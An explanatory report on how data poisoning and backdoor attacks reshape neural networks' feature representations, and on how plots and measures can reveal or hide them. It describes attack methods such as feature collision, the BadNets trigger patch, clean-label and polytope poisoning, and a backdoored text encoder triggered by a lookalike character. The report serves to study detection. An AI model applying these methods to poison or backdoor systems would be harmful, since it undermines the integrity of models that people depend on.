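# How Data Poisoning Changes a Network's Representations, and Whether the Change Reveals the Attack

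## What is poisoned training data, and what does a network's feature space show?

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of a machine-learning model's training data, the examples it learns from, by inserting samples or modifying existing ones. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* that an attacker can do this without a break-in, by leaving altered images on the web for a data-collecting bot to pick up.

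Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything, and the drop in accuracy usually reveals it. This report covers narrower attacks, in which the model stays accurate on ordinary inputs and fails only on those the attacker targets. Testing on clean data doesn't reveal these attacks, so researchers examine the numbers the network computes on the way to an answer. Training on poisoned data often rearranges these numbers in recognisable ways. How they are rearranged and how far a defender can rely on the change are separate questions. Most of the research concerns image classifiers.

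### The feature extractor and the final layer

An image classifier turns pixels into a probability for each class through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's output by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned constant to each result and applies a simple non-linear function. The resulting list of numbers is the layer's activation vector. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write the last step as

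$$y = \mathrm{softmax}(W a_L + b)$$

where $a_L$ is the activation vector of the last hidden layer, $W$ and $b$ are the final layer's weights and constants, and softmax converts scores into probabilities that add up to one.

The network can be split into a feature extractor, $f(x) = a_L$, which includes everything up to the last hidden layer, and a linear classifier whose only input is $f(x)$. The vector $f(x)$ is the input's representation, or its features, and the space of such vectors is the feature space. This space has 2,048 dimensions in the InceptionV3 network that Shafahi and colleagues attacked, and 512 in ResNet-18, a smaller network common in this research.

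Two inputs are close in $f$ when the distance $\|f(x) - f(x')\|$ is small. A trained network can give similar vectors to two photographs of elephants in different poses, even if almost every pixel differs. A change to the pixels that a person barely notices can also move an image far in $f$, and some attacks depend on this.

The final layer gives closeness a definite consequence. It assigns class $k$ the score $w_k \cdot f(x) + b_k$, and the highest score wins. Between classes $j$ and $k$, all that counts is the sign of

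$$(w_k - w_j)\cdot f(x) + (b_k - b_j).$$

The points where this expression equals zero form a flat boundary. For two inputs a distance $d$ apart in $f$, the expression differs by at most $\|w_k - w_j\|\,d$, so inputs that are close enough get the same label unless they lie near the boundary. But two inputs can also be far apart and still fall well inside the same class.

Training can change $f$ as well as the final layer, so the same image can get a new representation. The units of two separately trained networks need not correspond, so comparing raw coordinates across them means little. When researchers say a representation "moves", the useful meaning is that its position relative to the classes changes.

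### An attack on one image

In a targeted clean-label attack, the attacker picks one test image and tries to make the network misclassify it. The attacker cannot change that image or the training labels, and every poisoned sample has to look correctly labelled to a person.

In one experiment, Shafahi and colleagues tried to make a network classify a chosen photograph of an airplane as a frog, using images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. The attacker adjusts the pixels of frog pictures so that their representations are close to the airplane's, and also blends in a faint copy of the airplane. The pictures still look like frogs, so an honest labeller labels them as frogs. As the network learns to classify these altered pictures as frogs, it may come to classify the unaltered airplane as a frog too. With 50 poisoned frog pictures, the attack worked on 53%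 of randomly chosen airplanes, and on 70% of the 50 airplanes that the network had classified correctly but with the least confidence.

"Clean-label" is a matter of degree here. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that their altered frog images look more distorted than the dog images they made to target a bird image.

### Attacks with a trigger

In a backdoor attack, the attacker teaches the network to give a chosen answer for any input that contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. NIST notes that the attacker therefore needs some control over both the training data, to plant the association, and the test input, to add the trigger.

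The simplest version is dirty-label. Gu and colleagues took images of US stop signs, added a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, and relabelled them as speed-limit signs. The trained network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network without the backdoor, so it would have passed an ordinary accuracy check. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the sign in the photo as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

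The weakness is that the labels are plainly wrong. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, planted 100 such samples among 50,000 training images and ranked the images by how badly they fitted a classifier trained on 1,024 clean examples. The 300 worst-fitting images included about 20 of the poisoned ones.

A clean-label backdoor avoids this by using only images that already belong to the class the attacker wants. If that class is "bird", the attacker adds the trigger to pictures of birds and leaves the labels alone. This barely works without further changes to the images. Turner and colleagues found that even at 25% poisoning, only one class exceeded 50% attack success, because a network that can recognise the bird doesn't need the trigger to classify the picture. They therefore made the birds harder to recognise before adding the trigger, either with small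 adversarial perturbations (pixel changes computed to mislead a classifier) or with a generative model that shifts the picture slightly towards another class. The images still look like birds, but the trigger is now easier to learn. Later work on this variant includes *Checkerboard* (2026), which compares its own clean-label attack with ten earlier ones.

Four backdoor attacks recur often. BadNets, the attack on the stop signs, stamps a small fixed patch on training images and changes their labels. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) introduced Blend, which mixes a faint pattern, such as a Hello Kitty cartoon, into the whole image and labels the result with the attacker's label. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses a slight, smooth warping of the image as its trigger. The label-consistent attacks of Turner and colleagues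 put a patch on hard-to-recognise images whose labels are correct.

For WaNet, Nguyen and Tran assume that the attacker runs the whole training process, and they add a special training mode in which randomly warped images keep their correct labels. Without this mode, the network learned pixel-level artefacts instead of the warp. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) therefore lists WaNet among attacks that control training, and the other three as pure data poisoning. But some later studies run WaNet with an attacker who only supplies data, so two results for WaNet may concern rather different attacks.

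### Measuring the attack

The attack success rate of a backdoor is the share of triggered test inputs that the network assigns to the attacker's class. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines it over the whole test distribution, while Turner and colleagues exclude images that already belonged to the attacker's class. With ten equally common classes, a perfectly accurate network that ignores the trigger would score 10% under the first definition and zero under the second, so the second is a better measure of the attack's effect.

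An attack on one image either succeeds or fails, and the success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. Shafahi and colleagues count an attempt as successful only if the network assigns the image to the intended class, so an airplane mistaken for a ship does not count if the intended class was something else.

The poisoning rate is the share of training data that the attacker has altered or inserted, but it is sometimes given as a share of one class instead of the whole training set. In *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) poison 10% of the entire training set for dirty-label attacks and 25% of a single class for the label-consistent attack. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so the label-consistent attack poisons 1,250 images, or 2.5% of the whole set. The dirty-label attacks poison 5,000 images,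 all with the same label, and these slightly outnumber the roughly 4,500 clean images in that class. At a rate of 1%, about one in eleven images with that label would be poisoned. These proportions matter when interpreting any claim that poisoned samples "form a visible group".

### Which inputs are which

The word "target" has two opposite meanings in this literature. In work on backdoors, the target class is the one the attacker wants the network to choose. Shafahi and colleagues call the airplane the "target instance", airplanes the "target class", and frogs the "base class". From here on, the target class is always the class the attacker wants (frogs in that example), and the source class is the true class of the input under attack (airplanes). The airplane is called the chosen test image.

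With the words fixed, there are four groups to keep apart:

| Group | Backdoor on stop signs | Attack on one airplane | In the training set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean members of the target class | Ordinary speed-limit signs | Ordinary frogs | Yes |
| Clean members of the source class | Ordinary stop signs | Ordinary airplanes | Yes |
| Poisoned training samples | Stop signs with a yellow square, labelled "speed limit" | Altered frogs, labelled "frog" | Yes |
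| Inputs under attack | New stop signs with a yellow square (triggered inputs) | The unaltered airplane (chosen test image) | No |

The last two rows are the easiest to confuse. Confusing them does little harm in the stop-sign attack, where both contain the same kind of picture. But in a clean-label backdoor, the poisoned samples are birds with a trigger, while a triggered input might be a truck with a trigger. The strength of the trigger can also differ. In one of their attacks on face recognition, Chen and colleagues blended a pair of glasses into the training photographs at 20% opacity, then used the glasses at full opacity at test time. A plot of poisoned training samples is therefore not, by itself, evidence of where the triggered inputs lie.

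### Two observations

Researchers have observed inputs under attack moving towards the target class in feature space, which is called merging. Shafahi and colleagues trained all the layers of their network with 50 poisoned frog images. In a successful attack, the representation of the chosen airplane moved away from the other airplanes and in among the frogs. Abbasi and colleagues describe a similar pattern for one family of backdoors, which collapse the representations of many different inputs towards the target class.

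The second observation is separation within the target class, where poisoned and clean samples with the same label may form distinguishable groups. Liu and colleagues tracked this on CIFAR-10 with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional points on a plane and can distort the distances between groups. BadNets samples formed a distinct cluster early in training and later split into smaller ones. Blend samples formed a small, compact cluster away from the clean members. WaNet samples were mixed with clean ones at first and later separated into a looser group. Label-consistent samples started out scattered and gradually joined the clean members. Liu and colleagues call this merging too, but these poisoned training samples truly belong to the class, so this report calls it a lack of separation.

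Merging and separation can occur together. For example, suppose a feature space has only two coordinates, and the final layer outputs "speed limit" whenever the first is positive. Clean speed-limit signs cluster tightly around (5, 0) and stop signs around (−5, 0). Adding the yellow square moves a stop sign from (−5, 0) to (4, 6). Its distance from the centre of the speed-limit signs falls from 10 to about 6, its distance from the centre of the stop signs rises to almost 11, and the network outputs "speed limit", as the attacker intended. The remaining distance from the clean speed-limit signs is mostly along the second coordinate, which the final layer does not use. If the poisoned training samples are also around (4, 6), they form a separate group inside the target class.

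Real networks have far more room for this. With ten classes, the label depends on the differences between ten weight vectors, which span at most nine dimensions. In a 512-dimensional feature space, two inputs can therefore differ along at least 503 dimensions with no effect on the label. The final layer thus allows poisoned samples to be separated from the clean members of their class but does not require it, as the label-consistent samples show.

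## How are representations projected to two dimensions, and what is lost?

To plot 512-dimensional vectors on a page, researchers have to reduce each one to two numbers. Some methods pick a flat plane in feature space and discard the components perpendicular to it. Others discard the original coordinates and arrange the points so that close neighbours stay together. Each method loses different information, so the same vectors can appear merged in one plot and separate in another.

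### The class-centroid projection

Shafahi and colleagues built their plots around the two classes involved in the attack. The first axis runs through the two centroids, the mean representations $\mu_s$ of the source class and $\mu_t$ of the target class. The second comes from the final layer. Let $w$ be the target class's weight vector minus the source class's, which is perpendicular to the boundary between them. Part of $w$ usually points along the first axis. Subtracting that part leaves the direction of the second:

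$$e_1 = \frac{\mu_t-\mu_s}{\|\mu_t-\mu_s\|},\qquad v = w-(w\cdot e_1)\,e_1,\qquad e_2=\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

With the source centroid as the origin, an input $x$ appears at

$$\big(e_1\cdot(f(x)-\mu_s),\;\; e_2\cdot(f(x)-\mu_s)\big).$$

Because $w$ lies in the plotted plane, the boundary between the two classes appears as a straight line, and every point is on the correct side of it and at the correct distance from it. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020), a later attack on single images, uses the same projection for this reason. The projection discards everything outside the plane, which is 191 of the 193 feature dimensions in the network that Shafahi and colleagues plotted. The second axis, $v$, can also mean very little, because it is only a small remainder when $w$ is almost parallel to the line between the centroids.

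An example with three coordinates shows what the projection can lose. The source centroid is at (0, 0, 0), the target centroid is at (10, 0, 0), the centre of the triggered inputs is at (9, 0, 6), and $w$ = (1, 0.2, 0). The first axis is then (1, 0, 0). Removing that direction from $w$ leaves (0, 0.2, 0), so the second axis is (0, 1, 0). The plot keeps the first two coordinates and drops the third.

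The triggered inputs appear at (9, 0), one unit from the target centroid at (10, 0). The true distance is $\sqrt{1^2+0^2+6^2}$, or about 6.1. The plot correctly shows the triggered inputs far along the line from source to target. If the boundary passes midway between the two class centroids, the network also assigns them to the target class, as their plotted position suggests. But the plot doesn't show that they form a separate group, six units from the plotted plane.

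This error only goes one way. Projecting onto a plane can shorten a distance but never lengthen it, because

$$(\text{true distance})^2 = (\text{distance in the plot})^2 + (\text{distance off the page})^2.$$

A gap in a centroid plot therefore reflects a real gap in the full space, but points that overlap in the plot may still be far apart. Huang and colleagues plotted five poisoned samples well away from the chosen test image, so the samples had to be at least that far from it in the full space. An overlap needs other evidence that the points are close. Shafahi and colleagues had such evidence for the starting positions of their poisoned samples, because their method explicitly minimises the full-space distance to the chosen image.

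### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) ignores the labels and the classifier. It finds the direction in which the plotted points vary most, then the perpendicular direction in which they vary most after that, and so on. If $\bar f$ is the mean of the $n$ representations, these directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i)-\bar f\big)\big(f(x_i)-\bar f\big)^{\top},$$

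and each eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is the variance along its direction. A two-dimensional plot uses the two largest, and the share of the variance it shows is $(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)/\sum_k\lambda_k$.

Principal component analysis keeps as much of the variance as a linear projection to two dimensions can, but that may still be only a small share. The review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) reports that two components captured 49% of the variance in one set of mouse brain cells, under 7% for Wikipedia paragraphs that a language model had turned into vectors, and under 6% for human genomes. In the genome data, one population overlapped with others on the first two components but was separate from them on the third.

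PCA can show or miss the hidden gap in the three-coordinate example, depending on which points are plotted. With three tight groups of equal size, the plane of greatest variance passes through all three centres, so the plot shows the full distance of 6.1. If triggered inputs make up only 1% of the points, their offset adds a variance of about 0.36 (0.01 × 0.99 × 6²). If the clean points barely vary in that direction, PCA instead uses an unrelated direction with a variance of 1 as the second axis, and the triggered inputs land on top of the target class. Because PCA also projects onto a plane, a visible gap is real, but an overlap doesn't rule one out.

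### t-SNE and UMAP

Many figures in poisoning research use t-distributed stochastic neighbor embedding, or t-SNE, which van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) introduced in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*. It has no axes in feature space. It first converts distances into affinities, which express how strongly point $i$ counts point $j$ as a neighbour:

$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp\!\big(-\|f_i-f_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2\big)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\!\big(-\|f_i-f_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2\big)},\qquad p_{ij}=\frac{p_{j|i}+p_{i|j}}{2n}$$

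The scale $\sigma_i$ differs from point to point. The algorithm sets it so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours, a number the user chooses and which goes by the name of perplexity. It then gives each point a position $y_i$ on the page, computes affinities there with a different formula, and moves the points to bring the two sets of affinities as close together as it can:

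$$q_{ij}=\frac{(1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\|y_k-y_l\|^2)^{-1}},\qquad \text{minimise}\;\sum_{i\neq j}p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

Cluster sizes mean little under these formulas because $\sigma_i$ shrinks in dense regions and grows in sparse ones, so a tight cluster and a loose one can appear about equally large. Distances between clusters are also unreliable. Two points in different clusters have an affinity close to zero, so the sum hardly changes whether the map puts them moderately far apart or very far apart. The minimisation also has many local solutions, so different starting layouts can produce different arrangements of the same clusters.

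*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves a stronger result, that any t-SNE map with clear clusters could have come from data in which the clusters are as weakly separated as one likes. Adding the same constant $C$ to every squared distance in the data multiplies each exponential in $p_{j|i}$ by $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$. This factor cancels between the top and bottom of the fraction, so the map doesn't change. For example, suppose two clusters have distances of 1 inside them and 10 between them. Adding 10,000 to the squared distances turns these distances into about 100.0 and 100.5, so the clusters are barely separated, but t-SNE draws the same map. The clusters in a map therefore show which points are neighbours, but not how much closer neighbours are to each other than to other points.

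Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*, fine-tuned the text encoder of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, so that a single lookalike character in a prompt, such as a Cyrillic "o", makes the encoder produce the representation of a prompt the attacker has chosen. Their t-SNE plot shows 1,000 clean prompts and 100 triggered prompts, from an encoder with 32 backdoors. The triggered prompts form separate clusters, each of which includes the attacker's matching prompt. Struppek and colleagues caution that the plot could give the impression that triggered and clean prompts are not entangled. It shows only that the triggered prompts land in the same place as the attacker's prompt, because t-SNE separates a tight cluster from other points even if the cluster lies in the middle of the clean prompts in the full space.

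t-SNE can also hide real outliers, which matters because poisoned samples are usually a small minority. Bergam and colleagues plotted 5,050 records of financial activity, 50 of them fraudulent. PCA kept most of the fraudulent records apart from the rest, while t-SNE mixed them in. They also proved that in a large data set, however extreme a lone point is, t-SNE can separate it from the others by at most about 3.3 times the width of the rest of the map (for any map at least one unit wide). In practice, the separation seldom exceeded 0.2 times that width.

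Researchers disagree about whether t-SNE is suitable for finding outliers. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, say it is, partly because people did well at this task with t-SNE in an earlier user study. Perhaps t-SNE shows some outliers clearly but places others inside clusters. Even so, a map with no visible poisoned group is weak evidence that the data contain none.

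t-SNE also has advantages. Earlier proofs, which Bergam and colleagues review, guarantee that sufficiently compact and well-separated clusters appear as clusters on the map. Its insensitivity to a constant added to every squared distance can also be useful. Random noise in many dimensions adds roughly the same amount to each squared distance, so t-SNE filters it out.

UMAP, a newer method from 2018, also works from each point's nearest neighbours. De Bodt and colleagues describe both methods as systems of forces in which neighbours attract each other and all points repel each other. UMAP's attraction is stronger, so its clusters are more compact and the gaps between them are more striking, but those gaps are no more informative. Bergam and colleagues gave UMAP a data set and a near-copy whose clusters had almost no separation, and it drew similar clusters for both, in different positions.

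The warnings have had limited effect. Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 papers on visual data analysis and found that 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP. The papers often used these methods to compare distances between clusters or judge how well classes separate, tasks better suited to PCA. About 44% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method, and nearly all left out settings such as the perplexity or the random seed. The review did not cover poisoning research, but using a t-SNE map to claim that triggered inputs have moved "closer" to the target class is the same kind of misuse.

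### Measuring merging and separation in the full space

The remedy is to compute the quantity of interest from all the coordinates and use the picture as an illustration. For merging, the simplest quantity is the distance between centroids. Raw distances depend on the scale of a network's features, so it helps to divide by the distance between the two clean classes:

$$m=\frac{\|\mu_{\text{trig}}-\mu_t\|}{\|\mu_s-\mu_t\|}$$

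Here $\mu_{\text{trig}}$ is the centroid of the triggered inputs. An $m$ of 1 means the triggered inputs are as far from the target class as the source class is, and 0 means their centroid coincides with the target's. In the three-coordinate example, $m$ is 0.61, while the centroid plot suggests 0.1.

Closeness can also be judged in other ways. In one experiment, Shafahi and colleagues stopped adjusting a poisoned image once it was within 3 units of the chosen image, because 3 was the smallest distance between any two training images. Struppek and colleagues used cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and equals 1 when the directions match. In encoders with a single backdoor, the similarity between triggered prompts and the attacker's prompt averaged 0.89, compared with 0.22 in the clean encoder. This is good evidence that triggered prompts merge with the attacker's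 prompt, but finding out whether clean prompts lie in between would require comparing triggered prompts with clean ones.

Centroids also miss separation that leaves the means unchanged, for instance when one group surrounds another. The silhouette score uses individual points. For point $i$, let $a(i)$ be its average distance to the other members of its own group and $b(i)$ its average distance to the nearest other group. Then

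$$s(i)=\frac{b(i)-a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\,b(i)\}},$$

and the score of a grouping is the average over all points. It runs from −1 to 1. Values near 1 indicate compact groups far apart, and values near 0 indicate groups with little separation. To measure separation within the target class, the two groups are the poisoned and the clean samples that share its label.

A third measure is the accuracy of a linear separator. The researcher fits a flat boundary between the two groups on part of the data, then counts how often it is right on the rest. Testing on held-out data is essential because in 512 dimensions a flat boundary can perfectly split up to 513 points in almost any arrangement, even if the labels are random. Shafahi and colleagues make the same point about their own final layer, which had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training images to fit. If 1% of the samples are poisoned, labeling every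 sample clean is 99% accurate, so the researcher should average the accuracies for the two groups, which makes 50% the score for guessing.

The measures can disagree sharply. The table below compares them on the triggered inputs and the clean target class from the example. The two groups are the same size, and each is normally distributed around its centre with a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate. The last column keeps the same centres but adds 509 coordinates in which the groups differ only by random spread.

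| Measure | Full space, 3 dimensions | Centroid plot, 2 dimensions | Full space, 512 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between the centroids | 6.1 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Silhouette score | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Accuracy of the best linear separator | 99.9% | 69% | 99.9% |

In 512 dimensions, two members of the same group are typically about 32 units apart, so an offset of six units barely affects average distances, and the silhouette score falls almost to zero. The linear separator still separates the groups almost every time because it can use the one direction in which they differ. A low silhouette score therefore does not prove that poisoned samples have blended in, and high linear accuracy does not mean that they form a cluster someone could find without the labels.

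### What a sound figure reports

A figure should be labeled with the layer and epoch, because both can change the picture. For example, the BadNets cluster that Liu and colleagues followed broke into smaller ones as training went on. The labels should also identify each group and its size, and especially whether the marked points are poisoned training samples or triggered test inputs. De Bodt and colleagues recommend plotting large groups first, because they can cover small ones.

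The same inputs should also be plotted using their representations in a network trained without the poison. Even a clean network would separate the BadNets attack's relabelled stop signs from real speed-limit signs, because they are different signs, so a gap in the poisoned network is not necessarily caused by the poisoning. The centroids and axes need to be computed separately for each network.

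When Huang and colleagues measured attack success, they trained six networks with different random seeds for each of ten chosen images, because results varied between runs and between images. The same variation can affect a plot of the features, so one training run is not enough. t-SNE and UMAP layouts also depend on their own random seed. Repeating the layout on the same vectors with different seeds shows which patterns in the map are stable.

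Finally, the plot should come with a number that does not depend on it. For PCA, the share of variance explained shows how much the plot leaves out, but a claim about merging or separation also needs one of the full-space measures. *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) pairs its t-SNE plots with the performance of two detectors that use the network's features. In the plots, poisoned samples stand apart when the attack is strong and mix with clean ones when it is weak. The detectors' average AUC fell from about 0.98 to 0.73 in one comparison and 0.69 in the other. AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random poisoned sample as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing would score 0.5, so the features still held some trace of the poisoning where the plot showed a mixture.

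## How do representations move when the attack aims at one test image?

The idea that poisoning makes representations merge goes back to an attack by Shafahi and colleagues, which used poisoned frog images to make a network misclassify an airplane. The attack worked both when training could change only the final layer and when it could change every layer. Training only the final layer moved the decision boundary, while training every layer moved the airplane's representation. Later attacks also moved the representation of the chosen test image, but they used poisoned samples whose representations were far from it. This makes them harder to detect by checking which samples are close together.

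### Feature collision

The attacker starts with a network whose weights are known, a chosen test image $t$ from the source class, and a base image $b$, which is an ordinary member of the target class. The poisoned sample is then the solution to

$$p=\arg\min_{x}\;\|f(x)-f(t)\|^2+\beta\,\|x-b\|^2 .$$

The first term is small when the poisoned sample has almost the same representation as the chosen image. The second is small when the sample's pixels are almost those of the base image, so that a person still sees a frog. The constant $\beta$ balances the two. To solve the problem, Shafahi and colleagues repeatedly adjust the pixels to bring the representation closer to $f(t)$, then move them part of the way back towards $b$. The result is a picture of a frog, labelled "frog", that lies among the airplanes in feature space. They call this a feature collision.

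A network that has never trained on this picture would call it an airplane. Its label is "frog", so training has to resolve the conflict, and it can do so in two ways. Let $w$ be the target class's weight vector minus the source class's, and $c$ the matching difference in constants, so that the network prefers "frog" to "airplane" when $s(t)=w\cdot f(t)+c$ is positive. If primes mark the values after training on the poison, then

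$$s'(t)-s(t)=\underbrace{(w'-w)\cdot f(t)+(c'-c)}_{\text{the boundary moves}}+\underbrace{w'\cdot\big(f'(t)-f(t)\big)}_{\text{the image moves}} .$$

If the feature extractor is frozen, the last term is zero and only the boundary can move.

### With a frozen extractor, the boundary turns

Many practitioners take a network that someone else has trained, freeze everything except the final layer, and retrain that layer for their own task. Shafahi and colleagues did this with InceptionV3 on photographs of dogs and fish, using 900 training images of each and a single poisoned one. They ran the attack 1,099 times, targeting a different test image each time, and it always succeeded. The retrained network misclassified the target image with a median confidence of 99.6%, while its accuracy on the test set fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. The target image's representation did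 not move, because the layers that compute it were frozen. The decision boundary turned by an average of 23 degrees compared with training on clean data, mostly during the first epoch.

Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that the perfect score is due in large part to the setting, because a final layer with more weights than training images can fit every label, including the poisoned one.

The attack has succeeded much less often in tests on a larger training set. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, put 500 collision poisons among the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, froze a ResNet-18, and set a hard limit on how far any pixel could change. The attack succeeded in 15% of 20 trials with a limit of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, and in 35% with a limit of 22. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, kept the original soft penalty instead of a hard limit,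 and the attack succeeded in 40% of 20 trials.

One likely reason for the drop is that a final layer with 512 inputs isn't guaranteed to fit 50,000 images, so it can leave some poisoned samples on the wrong side of the decision boundary. Image size probably matters too. Shafahi and colleagues still had a 100% success rate when they limited pixel changes to 2, but they used ImageNet photographs, which have far more pixels to change than CIFAR-10 images.

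### With every layer training, the image moves

For the second kind of training, Shafahi and colleagues used a small version of AlexNet, an early image classifier. They first trained it on clean CIFAR-10 images, then added the poison and trained all layers for ten more epochs.

An attack with a single poisoned frog image failed. Before the extra training, the frog and the airplane overlapped in the centroid plot, as intended. Afterwards, the frog was back among the other frogs, the airplane was still among the airplanes, and the boundary had hardly changed. According to Shafahi and colleagues, the collision exploits flaws in the early layers, and training on the correctly labelled frog repairs those flaws, which undoes the collision.

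The successful attack used 50 different frog images as poisons, each overlaid with a copy of the airplane at 30% opacity. The airplane's representation moved into the frog class along with those of the poisons, while the boundary turned by only a fraction of a degree. To keep the airplane in its own class, the network would have had to learn features that distinguish it from 50 different frogs that all contain a faint copy of it, and it did not learn them.

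The attack succeeded more often with more poisons. When the attacker wanted birds classified as dogs, the attack succeeded about 60% of the time with 50 poisons, and less often when the overlay was fainter.

Shafahi and colleagues also removed the ingredients one at a time, in an attack on one airplane that the network had originally classified with about 70% confidence. With all the ingredients in place, most of the movement happened in the first epoch. The attack failed when they removed either the overlay or the optimisation that makes the representations collide. It also failed when they made all 50 poisons from the same frog picture, because repeated training on altered versions of one picture makes a network resistant to such alterations. Because they tested a single chosen image, the results show that each ingredient was needed there but not how much each usually contributes.

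The difference between 23 degrees and almost none may not be due only to freezing the earlier layers, because the experiments also used different networks and tasks. Shafahi and colleagues also trained the frozen network's final layer from random weights for 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01, but trained the full network from its existing weights for 10 epochs at a rate of 0.0000185. Such small steps leave the final layer little chance to turn, whether or not the other layers can train. A better test would change only which layers can train. Even so, if the boundary barely moves and the airplane ends up on the other side of it, the airplane's representation must have moved.

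### Surrounding the image instead of matching it

Even with a frozen extractor, being close to the chosen image is neither necessary nor always enough. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, place several poisoned samples around the image, so that its representation is a weighted average of theirs:

$$f(t)=\sum_j a_j f(p_j),\qquad a_j\ge 0,\quad \sum_j a_j=1 .$$

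The set of all such averages is a convex polytope, which gives the attack its name. Because the final layer is linear, the image's score is the same weighted average of the poisons' scores, $s(t)=\sum_j a_j\,s(p_j)$. If every poison has a positive score, so does the image. Any final layer that fits the poisons therefore misclassifies the image. Zhu and colleagues also prove that if the image's representation lies outside the polytope, some linear classifier can fit the poisons and still classify the image correctly.

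For example, suppose the chosen image is at (0, 0). Two poisons at (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) are each about 1.1 units away, but a vertical boundary at 0.5 separates them from the image. Two poisons at (0, 3) and (0, −3) are almost three times as far away, but no straight line can separate both of them from the image, because it lies directly between them.

The polytope attack's looser requirement helps when the attacker doesn't know the victim's weights, because poisons that collide with the target in one network seldom do so in another. Zhu and colleagues used five poisoned ship images to attack frog images in networks with frozen feature extractors. Feature collision's success rate never exceeded 50% on any of the eight architectures they tested, while the polytope attack's rate reached or came close to 50% on most of them.

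When all layers were free to train, a polytope built only in the penultimate layer's features almost never worked, because the arrangement doesn't last once the layers below it change. Zhu and colleagues had to build one at several depths of the network. The attack then succeeded more than 60% of the time on the architectures they had used to make the poisons, but it still rarely worked on GoogLeNet, which has a rather different design.

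### Poisons that do not collide

Huang and colleagues' MetaPoison attack picks pixel changes that make a network trained on the altered images more likely to misclassify the chosen test image. It does not aim for any particular position in feature space.

Huang and colleagues first repeated the setting of the 50 frogs, in which all layers of an already trained network are trained further. Without any overlay, MetaPoison reached 100% success with about 25 poisoned images out of 50,000. The five poisons they plotted, which lay well away from the chosen image, came from one of these successful attacks. Before the extra training, these poisons did not even lie among the source class, yet afterward the chosen image was on the target class's side of the boundary.

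Feature collision is harder when the network is trained from scratch, because the attacker has no trained feature extractor in which to make the images collide. When Huang and colleagues tested it with poisoned dog images and target bird images, it had a success rate of 0% at every poisoning rate. MetaPoison succeeded 40–90% of the time with 1% of the training set poisoned, depending on the architecture and the pair of classes.

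They also plotted the penultimate layer at several points during one successful from-scratch attack with 50 poisons. The two classes overlapped at the start. As training separated them, the chosen image moved steadily out of its own class towards the target class, and was still doing so at the last epoch, 199. The poisons ended up in the target class, on the side nearest the source class.

The network's output followed a similar course in a much larger experiment, which does not depend on a projection. Huang and colleagues chose one image of a bird and trained 72 networks on clean data, 72 with 0.5% of the data poisoned and 72 with 5%. At each step they recorded a loss that is negative when the network calls the bird a dog and positive when it doesn't. The loss began at about the same level in all the networks, then rose to around 12 in the clean ones and fell to around −6 in those with 5%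 poison. At 0.5% it stayed near zero, so whether the attack worked depended on the random seed and on when the loss was measured. The ordinary accuracy curves of the three groups were indistinguishable.

A final set of plots follows another successful attack through the layers of one fully trained network. In the early layers, the poisons lay in the region of the source class, although they were labelled as the target class and looked like it. The poisons and the chosen image moved to the target class only in the fifth and last convolutional layer. Huang and colleagues infer that the poisons share high-level features with the chosen image, and suggest that a defender might be able to use the late move as a warning sign. This is one attack on one small network, and overlap in a projection is weak evidence of closeness. Still, someone who inspected an earlier layer of this network would not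 have seen the poisons and the chosen image join the target class.

### How distant poisons can move the image

A training step changes the weights in the direction that most reduces the loss on the current examples, which is the negative of the loss gradient. Let $\bar g_p$ be the average gradient of the poisons, and $g_t$ the gradient that the chosen image would produce if it were in the training set with the attacker's label. A small step of size $\eta$ on the poisons changes the loss on the mislabelled image by about

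$$-\eta\; g_t\cdot \bar g_p .$$

Training on the poisons has much the same effect as training on the test image with the wrong label if both produce gradients that point in similar directions. Yang and colleagues argue that successful attacks must keep these gradients aligned throughout training.

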